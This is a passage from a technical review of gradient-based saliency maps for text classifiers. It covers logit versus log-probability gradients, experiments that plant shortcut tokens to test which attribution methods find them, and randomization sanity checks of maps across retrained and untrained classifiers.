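Maps of a single logit have another problem, which would remain even if every vector were a valid input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function h of the input to every logit changes no probability, because exp(h) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of h, which can be anything.

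For example, let h be 50 times the first number in the embedding of the text's first word. If the original logit gradients are small, the first word will score about 50 in every logit map, whatever the word is. The classifier's probabilities stay exactly the same.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed the effect on a large image classifier. They computed a quantity from one corner of the image and added it to all the classifier's logits. Maps based on a logit then highlighted that corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while maps based on a probability did not change. They note that further training would not remove the addition, because it has no effect on the loss.

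Switching from the logit to the log-probability avoids this problem. The log-probability of class k is

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding h to every logit raises both terms on the right by h, so their difference and all its derivatives stay the same. The difference between two logits and its derivatives also stay the same, since that difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

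A classifier with a single logit is not affected either. Its logit is z = log(p / (1 − p)), so any change to z changes p.

This is a reason to prefer log-probabilities when there are several logits, but it doesn't make their gradients reliable in general. Two classifiers can still agree on every text and have different log-probability gradients. f and g are an example if we treat them as single logits. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradients of the loss are close to zero when the classifier is very confident, so a little noise from training can dominate them.

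The choice of output also affects the measured effect of removing a word. If h depends on a word, removing it changes every logit even when no probability changes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which delete parts of an image measure changes in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit.

### Why gradients often look meaningful anyway

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier also contains an implicit model of the data. One can read exp(zₖ) as proportional to the joint probability of an image and class k, so the gradient of the logit points towards images more typical of the class. If this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images, the gradients will also reflect the structure of real images.

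Srinivas and Fleuret tested this idea by training versions of an 18-layer network on small photographs from 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective, score matching, that brought the implicit model closer to the data. Another had an objective that pushed it further away. The first produced clearer gradient maps than the ordinary network, and the second produced noisier ones. The first network also kept more of its accuracy when they replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest.

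Score matching improved the maps but lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 78.0% to 72.2%. A simpler penalty on large gradients gave similarly clear maps and an accuracy of 76.6%.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used maps from all the versions to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. Maps from the score-matched network identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own maps did. This supports their explanation, but it casts doubt on the usual reading of saliency maps as showing what a particular classifier relied on, since much of a map's clarity may come from the data instead.

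They leave open why ordinary training should produce a good implicit model, and they ran these experiments only on images. A slightly altered photograph is still a possible photograph, so it makes sense to ask how probable it is. But a vector halfway between the embeddings of "film" and "dull" never occurs in any text, and it is unclear what distribution a text classifier's gradients would have to match there.

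## Classifiers trained to rely on planted words

Bastings and colleagues mapped the "eastwood" review with four methods. The name ranked highest under the gradient norm, in the middle under integrated gradients, and lowest under gradient times input and LIME. All four maps concern the same prediction, so they can hardly all show what the classifier relied on. Studying them more closely doesn't reveal which, if any, is right, because the classifier may have learned to use an actor's name even though a person wouldn't treat it as evidence that a review is positive or negative.

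Deciding between the methods requires knowing in advance which tokens a classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues trained such classifiers by planting artificial tokens that determine the label. On BERT, the gradient norm almost always ranked these tokens highest, which is the strongest evidence in its favour so far.

### The protocol

Earlier researchers judged saliency maps by human annotations, by changes in the predicted probability or by the scores of a simpler model, and these standards led to conflicting recommendations. Planting tokens is a five-step procedure that avoids all three standards.

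1. Choose a rule by which certain tokens determine the label. The tokens must not occur anywhere in the original data.
2. Take a random sample of the original texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each text by the rule, whatever the text itself says. Add these texts to the original training set, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged set and another of the same design on the original set.
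4. Test both classifiers on new texts that all contain the planted tokens.
5. Compute a map for each of these texts and check how highly it ranks the planted tokens.

The fourth step verifies that the classifiers rely on the planted tokens. Nothing else in the test texts predicts the label, so a classifier that ignores these tokens can do no better than chance. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% accuracy. Those trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7% in every setting, so they must have used the planted tokens. They still classified ordinary texts by their content, since their average accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that human annotations can't supply such controlled ground truth about what a model relies on.

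There were three kinds of rule:

- **Single token.** The token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token, "contoken", is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts. Classifiers of film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means little by itself. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so the classifier couldn't predict the label from that token alone.

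They applied each rule to short sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), full reviews from IMDB (about ten times longer), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM in each of the nine resulting settings.

Their main measure is precision, which for the single-token rule is the share of texts in which the planted token scores highest. For the other rules, it is the share of the top two places that planted tokens occupy. They also report how far down the ranking, on average, the last planted token appears.

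### Results for BERT and the LSTM

Each cell gives the precision for short film sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, mean of the gradient | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.41, 0.44 |
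| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
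| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.79, 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |

(The figures for the mean are from logits; with probabilities they range from 0.34 to 0.46. Integrated gradients has a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and zeros for the LSTM, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.)

On BERT, the gradient norm reached a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings and 0.87 in the worst. LIME did as well with single tokens but clearly worse with the two-token rules, even though it runs the classifier thousands of times per text.

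On the LSTM, the norm's precision was close to 0.5 in all six two-token settings, so it typically put one planted token in the top two and missed the other, sometimes by a long way. For ordered pairs in full film reviews, finding both tokens meant going down to 50th place on average. Gradient times input, one of the worst methods on BERT, beat the norm on the LSTM in seven of the nine settings and tied with it in another, so a developer who had tested the methods on only one classifier would have chosen badly for the other.

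Each method's settings also mattered a great deal. On BERT, integrated gradients did worse in most tests with a baseline of padding tokens than with mask tokens, and its precision fell to 0.14 for ordered pairs in short sentences. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm may work so much better on BERT than on the LSTM partly because of BERT's residual connections. Each layer of BERT adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which gives derivatives a direct route back to the embeddings and might make them less noisy. They didn't test this hypothesis. BERT is also about twenty times larger than their LSTM and had extensive pretraining, which could also help explain the difference.

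Noise is also not an obvious explanation for finding one token of a pair and missing the other, when the same LSTM design gave a precision of 0.95 and 1.00 for single tokens in film reviews. Saturation could produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier computes

f = s · tanh(3c)

where s is 1 for "#1" and −1 for "#0", and c is 1 if "contoken" is present and 0 if it isn't. With both tokens in the text, the slope with respect to s is 0.995, while the slope with respect to c has a size of only 0.03. The norm would rank "contoken" far down the list. But removing it would lower f to zero, so the classifier depends on it completely.

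### A wrong sign

Gradient times input was one of the methods that failed on BERT. For single planted tokens in short sentences, it ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the token's average rank was 17. A random order of about 20 tokens would have given an average of around 11. The average could be this bad only if the token was usually near the very bottom when it wasn't first. The planted token therefore probably stood out in most texts, but often with a strongly negative score, as if it were evidence against the label it had determined.

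The mean of the gradient shows the same pattern. It ranked the planted token first in 41% of these texts, but the token's average rank was 12. One would expect this if the token's gradient is steep but its several hundred components happen to have a positive sum in some texts and a negative sum in others.

The gradient norm has no sign, so it cannot make sign errors. The lack of a sign is usually a weakness, but it helps here because the test measures only whether the planted tokens rank first.

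BERT's design may explain why gradient times input gets the sign wrong so often. Before its first attention layer, BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector's length hardly affects the later layers. Gradient times input measures the slope along the vector's own direction. If a program computes the gradient just before the rescaling, the score is close to zero for every token, and its sign is largely arbitrary.

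Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would have the same problem, since the points along its path are scaled-down copies of the text. The two methods did have identical precision in all nine settings. Bastings and colleagues report this agreement without explaining it, and the explanation given here depends on where in the network they took the gradient.

### "Dragon" and "lizard"

At about the same time, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, ran a similar test and got a very different result. They took 30% of the training examples in a set of film-review sentences and added "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones. They then checked how often a saliency map for BERT ranked the added word first. Gradient maps ranked it first in only 12.1% of texts, and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

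They had reduced each gradient to the mean of its components. They noted that the mean, unlike the norm, gives a sense of which tokens have a positive influence and which have a negative one. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the poor result. Their own figures partly support this, since changing from the mean to the norm raised precision from 0.41 to 0.99 for the same kind of shortcut in the same dataset.

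But 0.41 is more than three times 12.1%, so the mean probably doesn't account for the whole gap. "Dragon" and "lizard" are ordinary words with embeddings from BERT's pretraining, whereas "#0" and "#1" were new to the model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also don't report checking that the classifier relied on the added words. If it sometimes classified a sentence by its other words, a low score for "dragon" would have been correct.

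### Why a sensitivity score finds planted tokens

A gradient norm measures how steeply the output changes, which may not match what the classifier relied on. In this experiment, however, there are good reasons for the two to match.

When a planted token is present, the classifier has to ignore the rest of the text, because the planted label contradicts the text about half the time. A simple function that does this is

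f = (1 − g) · r + g · 10s

where r is the sentiment of the review, g is 1 if a planted token is present and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 for "#1" and −1 for "#0". With a planted token in the text, g is 1, so the words of the review have a slope of zero. The slope with respect to s is 10. The planted token has the highest score partly because the output depends on it so strongly and partly because it no longer depends on anything else.

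The logit's slope with respect to the planted token is also likely to be steep, because replacing "#0" with "#1" must move the logit from clearly negative to clearly positive. If the logit rises by 10 and the two embeddings are 2 apart, its average slope along the line between them is 5. The slope at either end could still be close to zero if the logit levelled off there, but the results suggest that in BERT it usually didn't.

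In the other half of the texts, the planted label agrees with the review. Deleting the planted token from such a text might not change the prediction, since the review alone would lead to the same label. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with texts whose planted label always contradicted the original one, and got very similar results.

Every test text contained a shortcut that the classifier used, so the experiment measured how often a method finds a shortcut but not how often it wrongly flags a token that the classifier doesn't rely on. A newly added token might have a large gradient just because its embedding is unusual. For example, if a network rescales every vector to a standard size, halving a vector's length leaves the output the same but doubles the gradient. New tokens with short embeddings would then get high scores regardless of how the classifier used them.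 The training data for the two-token rules included ordinary texts that could test this, because each contained a single planted token that didn't determine the label. Bastings and colleagues don't report how the gradient norm ranked that token.

### Weaker shortcuts and larger models

All the figures come from a single training run per setting, and all the tasks are two-class tasks in English. The planted tokens also differ from most real shortcuts because they occur only where the experimenters put them and always override the rest of the text.

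Ratings in film reviews have a weaker effect. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the ratings from reviews that contained one, BERT changed its label for 9% of the reviews. Reversing the rating, for example from 8 to 2, changed the label for 34%. The classifier relied on the ratings to some extent, but not as it would rely on "#0". Even with the mean, the gradient maps had a rating among their top five tokens for 64% of the reviews.

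The closest test of the norm on natural words comes from Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They studied hate speech classifiers, which can react to the mere mention of a group. For each text, they replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as a different religion, and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class changed. They then tested whether this change was larger in texts where the group's name had a high score.

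The L2 norm of the gradient was among the best of 16 variants, both on BERT and on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model prompted to judge the texts. Deleting or masking the word did best on BERT, and the norm-based methods did best on Qwen3-4B. Variants that used the mean did considerably worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the need to get the direction of each token's influence right. This fits the wrong signs in the planted-token experiment. The result matters because they compared the scores with the effect of a stated replacement, and nobody had planted the bias.

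They excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering. They found that predictions from such models traced back mainly to the intermediate reasoning and much less to the input text. A map of the input alone would therefore omit most of what the answer depended on.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six language models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The shortcut came from the prompt rather than from training. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, of which nine fitted two different rules and only one showed which rule was right. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. The researchers checked whether a map would give this decisive example the highest total score.

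The gradient norm (here the L1 norm) usually did better than gradient times input, and integrated gradients did worst of the three. But gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, and no method worked well on three of the six tasks, which involved features such as verb forms and capital letters. So the norm still usually outperformed the other two gradient methods on these models, but without its earlier near-perfect precision.

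Removing the decisive example was generally the best way to identify it, though even this often failed. The models had a default rule for each task. On one task, when the default rule was correct, Gemma-2-2B still answered 98% of the questions correctly without the decisive example. A model may not need an example that was designed to be decisive, which is why the verification step matters so much in the planted-token protocol.

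Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier studies with planted words for covering only extreme cases. They used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, on reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, but inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%.

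They then tested how well different scores could separate these names from random ones. Integrated gradients did worse than both LIME and a new method that traces the decision through the network's attention. They did not test the gradient norm, so it remains unknown how well the norm would find this milder kind of shortcut.

### Maps of classifiers with nothing to find

A map always has a highest-scoring token, even if the classifier hasn't learned anything. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was no pattern to learn, and the classifiers performed at about chance level. If the maps had reflected this, the top token would have been equally likely to be in any position.

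The top token clustered in certain positions, most strongly for plain gradients in most settings. Kamp and colleagues measured the clustering on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. No other method scored above 0.37. The pattern was too consistent across ten training runs per model to be random noise.

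Plain gradients did not stand out in this way when Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which both learned to do almost perfectly. This suggests that the bias matters most when a classifier has no strong cue to rely on. That is a problem for people searching for shortcuts, because they don't know beforehand whether there is one.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

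In the planted-token experiment, the researchers knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For each set of images, they trained some networks to rely on an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag in the corner of the picture, and trained others without the cue. They confirmed that the first group relied on the cue by adding it to new images and checking whether the predictions changed.

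The gradient maps were scored by their visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with identical images scoring 1.

| Images with the tag | Network relies on the tag | Network doesn't rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network didn't, and for dogs slightly more. The planted-token experiment could not detect this kind of false alarm. It may be less common in text, because tokens have no edges or contrast to produce steep gradients, but no one has yet tested this in the same way. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

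Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps of images without the tag. The networks that relied on the tag and those that didn't produced rather different maps, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. The difference couldn't lead anyone to the tag, because it wasn't in the images.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image. When the classifier relied on an artificial cue, these participants gave a median answer of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. People who saw only the predictions gave a median answer of 4. The maps made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier.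 The median was 2 only among people who had received the warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which tests a network for concepts that the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal even unsuspected shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

A saliency map can also highlight only words that appear in the text being explained. If a shortcut occurs in 0.3% of reviews, like the actors' names in GPT-2's training data, a person who inspects the maps of 100 random reviews has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing it. The planted-token experiment avoided this problem because every text contained the shortcut.

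Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by searching the training data. For a given text, one version of their method finds the training examples most and least similar to it, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The words with the most weight in that classifier are suspected of being planted. This version identified "dragon" or "lizard" in 99% of cases. They also asked nine graduate students to find planted adjectives, names and pronouns. The students identified 32% of them using maps from integrated gradients and 47% using a related version of the method, which highlights words in influential training examples.

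## Retrained and untrained classifiers that yield similar maps

To check a saliency map against planted tokens, researchers have to train a special classifier whose decisive tokens they know. Randomization tests don't require this knowledge because they compare maps of the same text from different models. If a map explains what a classifier learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning. But two classifiers that behave alike should have similar maps, or their users could infer different reasons for the same label.

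Zafar, Donini and colleagues' *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tested whether saliency maps agree between two trained classifiers and differ between a trained classifier and a partly untrained one. The gradient norm did badly on both tests. On average, its top tokens overlapped by 68% between two trained classifiers, and by 69% between a trained classifier and one whose final layers contained random numbers.

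### Random networks and edge detectors

The tests come from image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights remained. They compared the map at each stage with the original. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

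Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. People had liked these maps because they were crisp and outlined the object.

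For gradient times input and integrated gradients, how similar the maps stayed after randomization depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the maps after randomizing several blocks of layers, and the absolute values still ranked the pixels in a similar order. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

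They also note that the gradient of a linear model must change when its weights do. This doesn't hold for gradient-norm maps of text. In the toy classifier that sums embeddings, random weights would change the saliency score, but all tokens would still have equal scores.

### Sixteen text classifiers

Zafar and colleagues used four datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length in words |
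|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news headlines, by sentiment | 4,846 | 3 | 22 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST2) | 9,613 | 2 | 19 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 50,000 | 2 | 227 |
| Biographies, by profession | 397,907 | 28 | 61 |

For each dataset they built classifiers on four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, "distilled" version of each). An encoder turns tokens into vectors that reflect their context. To each encoder they added a head that averages these vectors and passes the result through two more layers to get the logits. They trained the head from random starting values, and either trained the encoder's last two layers with it or kept the whole encoder fixed. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 95%.

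Each of the 16 classifiers had two counterparts. The first had the same design and training data but different starting values in the head, and it gave the same label as the original for 88% to 98% of test texts. The second was a copy of the original with random numbers in the head and an unchanged encoder. Zafar and colleagues call this copy "untrained", though only its head is untrained.

The comparison used Jaccard similarity, which takes the top 25% of tokens from each map, ignoring their order, and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. For a film-review sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", two trained classifiers both predicted "positive". The top tokens of one were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". The other's were "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def" (BERT's tokenizer splits "deftly"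 into "def" and "##tly"). The lists share two tokens and contain ten distinct tokens in total, so the similarity is 2/10, or 20%.

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would have a similarity of about 14%. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 68% share about 81% of their tokens.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and random head | Cases where the two figures are within 10 points |
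|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

(The three gradient methods all use the L2 norm to get one score per token. Comparing only the top 10% of tokens gave similar results.)

SHAP behaved as the reasoning behind the tests requires, because its maps overlapped much more between trained classifiers than between a trained one and a random one. The average overlap in the second comparison was 29%, or 25% without an odd case of 85% for RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the random head apparently gave every review the same label. For the gradient norm, using a random head changed the maps no more than retraining did. In one headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the norm selected the same eight tokens for both classifiers, including "down" but also "friday",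 a comma and a full stop.

### How many tokens must go

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether the high-scoring tokens mattered to the classifier. They replaced tokens with the "unknown" token, highest score first, until the classifier's predicted label changed. The infidelity of the scores is the percentage of tokens replaced by that point, so lower is better. Tests of this kind have problems that depend on how one deletes a word. The figures here are averages over the four encoders.

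| Scores | Headlines | Film sentences | Full film reviews | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 63% | 53% | 50% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 63% | 46% | 45% | 21% |
| SHAP | 52% | 26% | 13% | 15% |
| Random | 70% | 66% | 61% | 52% |

In all 16 cases, the norm beat random scores and SHAP beat the norm. On full film reviews, half the text had to be replaced to change the label when following the norm's ranking, compared with about an eighth when following SHAP's. So the norm carries some information about what these classifiers depend on, though much less than SHAP. Gradient times input averaged 62%, no better than random, which fits its poor results on BERT in the planted-token experiment.

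With random heads, the norm still beat random scores in 15 of the 16 cases. The averages were 34% for the norm, 43% for random scores and 23% for SHAP, excluding RoBERTa on full reviews, where almost no amount of deletion changed the label. Zafar and colleagues count the norm's advantage over random scores as a failure, because they expected scores for an untrained model to be no better than random ones.

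That expectation seems wrong. A network with random weights is still a definite function of its input, and its output depends on some words more than on others. A faithful method should find those words even if the function is senseless. The result does show that a good infidelity score is no evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible, so Zafar and colleagues are right to advise comparing such scores with those of an untrained model.

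### What a random head leaves in place

The 69% overlap is harder to dismiss, but its interpretation depends on what the random head changed. All three classifiers in a comparison have the same pretrained encoder. The untrained copy also has the original's fine-tuned encoder layers, which the retrained classifier lacks, so in that respect the copy is closer to the original.

The earlier toy classifier shows how much this can matter when its head, w, is changed from (2, −1) to (1, 1). The position weights serve as the encoder and stay fixed at 0.7 for the last word and 0.1 for each of the others.

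| Token | Norm, trained head | Norm, random head | Contribution, trained head | Contribution, random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| dull | 1.57 | 0.99 | −2.1 | 0 |

With the new head, "dull" contributes nothing to the output and "plot" contributes most. Yet "dull" still scores seven times as high as every other word, and the two maps are identical once their colours are scaled. A method that measures contributions, such as SHAP, would give quite different maps.

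In a real encoder, the match is only approximate. The gradient for token i is Jᵢᵀv, where v is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the averaged vector that enters the head, and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of that averaged vector with respect to the token's embedding. Only v depends directly on the head. If v points in a random direction, the gradient's expected squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ, so tokens that strongly affect the encoder's output tend to score high under any head. SHAP scores also have a sign, which a new head can reverse, and this may explain part of the gap between 69% and 29%.

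*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about networks in general. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, the output can't respond to it either, whether the upper layers are trained or random. A faithful map must give that part a low score in both cases. Some similarity between the maps is therefore correct when only the top layers are randomized, and a method could avoid it only by being less faithful.

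The accuracy of the untrained copies also suggests that they kept some of what they had learned. SST2 has two classes of nearly equal size, so a classifier with no information about sentiment would score about 50%. With random heads, the four classifiers scored 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%. A classifier that scores 21% separates positive from negative sentences fairly well but swaps the labels. The norm ignores the sign of a gradient, so a similar map might well be appropriate for a classifier with a reversed head.

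The untrained classifier's low accuracy also limited which texts were compared, because Zafar and colleagues compared maps only where both classifiers predicted the same label. The original BERT classifier was right on 87% of SST2 sentences and its untrained copy on 21%, so the two agreed on at most 34% of them.

None of this justifies the usual reading of the map. When the encoder stays frozen during training, everything the classifier has learned about sentiment or professions is in the head, and a map that hardly changes with the head can reveal little about what was learned. But the experiment doesn't show that gradient-norm maps are entirely independent of training. Showing that would require randomizing the encoder too, which Zafar and colleagues leave to future work.

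### Two good classifiers can use different words

The 68% overlap between trained classifiers is limited evidence against the norm, because correct maps of two classifiers can also differ. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", one classifier may rely mainly on the first word and another on the second. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of the differences, along with the tendency of neural networks to stay confident when most of a text is missing.

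They call their pairs of classifiers almost functionally equivalent, but they base this on the labels the classifiers assign to the test texts. Two classifiers can agree on those labels and still respond differently to a text with a word removed. Even identical outputs for every possible text would not guarantee identical gradients, as the cubic toy classifier showed.

SHAP offers a partial check because it uses only the classifier's outputs on altered texts. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions (2023)* gives a bound implying that such scores change little if the model changes little. SHAP's overlap between trained classifiers was only 65%, slightly below the gradient norm's. Sampling error or near-ties around the 25% cut-off may cause some of that disagreement, but the simplest explanation is that the classifiers weigh words differently.

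The disagreement matters either way to a person who receives the explanation. Zafar and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to invest in a financial product. If retraining changes a fifth of the highlighted words, the highlights describe one classifier, and it would be a mistake to treat them as the reasons a text is positive.

### A test with the opposite result

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) concluded that text maps are more sensitive to randomization than image maps. They trained BERT on SST2, then randomized it from the classification layer down through the encoder, with ten random draws at each stage. They computed maps with integrated gradients, summing the signed values across each token's embedding dimensions, and compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1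 for maps with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for exact opposites.

The median similarity was close to zero, and the maps looked arbitrary once the top layer was random. But for an image network, maps from integrated gradients kept the outlines of the picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline, which reproduces the picture in the map. The numbers in an embedding have no such visible pattern, and adding them up cancels much of the effect.

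Randomizing only the top layer is close to what Zafar and colleagues did, so the results conflict unless the methods explain the difference. The signs of the scores probably explain much of it. Suppose three tokens score 3, −1 and 0.5, and a random top layer changes the scores to −3, 1 and −0.5. The cosine similarity is −1, although the same tokens stand out and a norm would be unchanged. If random layers reverse the signs about half the time, the median similarity will be near zero even when the same tokens stand out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that rank correlations varied more for text than for images around a median near zero, as one would expect if the signs often reversed, but they didn't test this explanation.

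Another weakness in their comparison of text with images is that they relied on different measures, SSIM (an index of structural similarity between pictures) for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation on the images, it too fell to about zero once the last layer was random. They also based the main results on single examples, then repeated the tests with ten.

The two papers are compatible because signed maps of text change when the head changes, while unsigned maps mostly keep the same top tokens. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized the encoder but did not test the gradient norm, so neither paper includes the experiment that would settle the matter for the norm.

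### Criticism of the tests themselves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may well respond most strongly to it, and a trained network should too. Similar maps on such a task therefore don't reveal a fault in the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, both highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random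 network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strong enough to choose between methods.

Binder and colleagues found that randomization tests can rank methods in the wrong order. Guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods on these tests, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the network's output fell. One reason is that noise improves a method's score on the randomization tests. Two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be, so a method that returned random scores would get the best result. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which makes gradient methods look better than they are. Binder and colleagues recommend using the tests only to check whether randomization has any effect.

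Noise can't explain Zafar and colleagues' main result, however, because it would also lower the overlap between two trained classifiers. SHAP's drop from 65% to 29% must therefore come from the random head. Integrated gradients' overlap of 50% with the random head would look respectable without the comparison between trained classifiers, where retraining alone gives 56%.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the randomization tests for image classifiers. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. This made maps from gradient methods look more alike before and after randomization, and the results for these methods worsened more than for any others. Another version measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is randomized. It often ranked guided backpropagation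 above plain gradients, and no method was consistently best. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat under randomization, so every method passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

The choice of similarity measure still matters in current work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of an image network as one diagnostic among several, and cites Binder and colleagues' objections. For one of its methods, the maps before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of 0.45 to 0.56. The rank correlation suggests that the maps don't depend on those layers, while the SSIM suggests a strong dependence.

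### Random networks as a baseline

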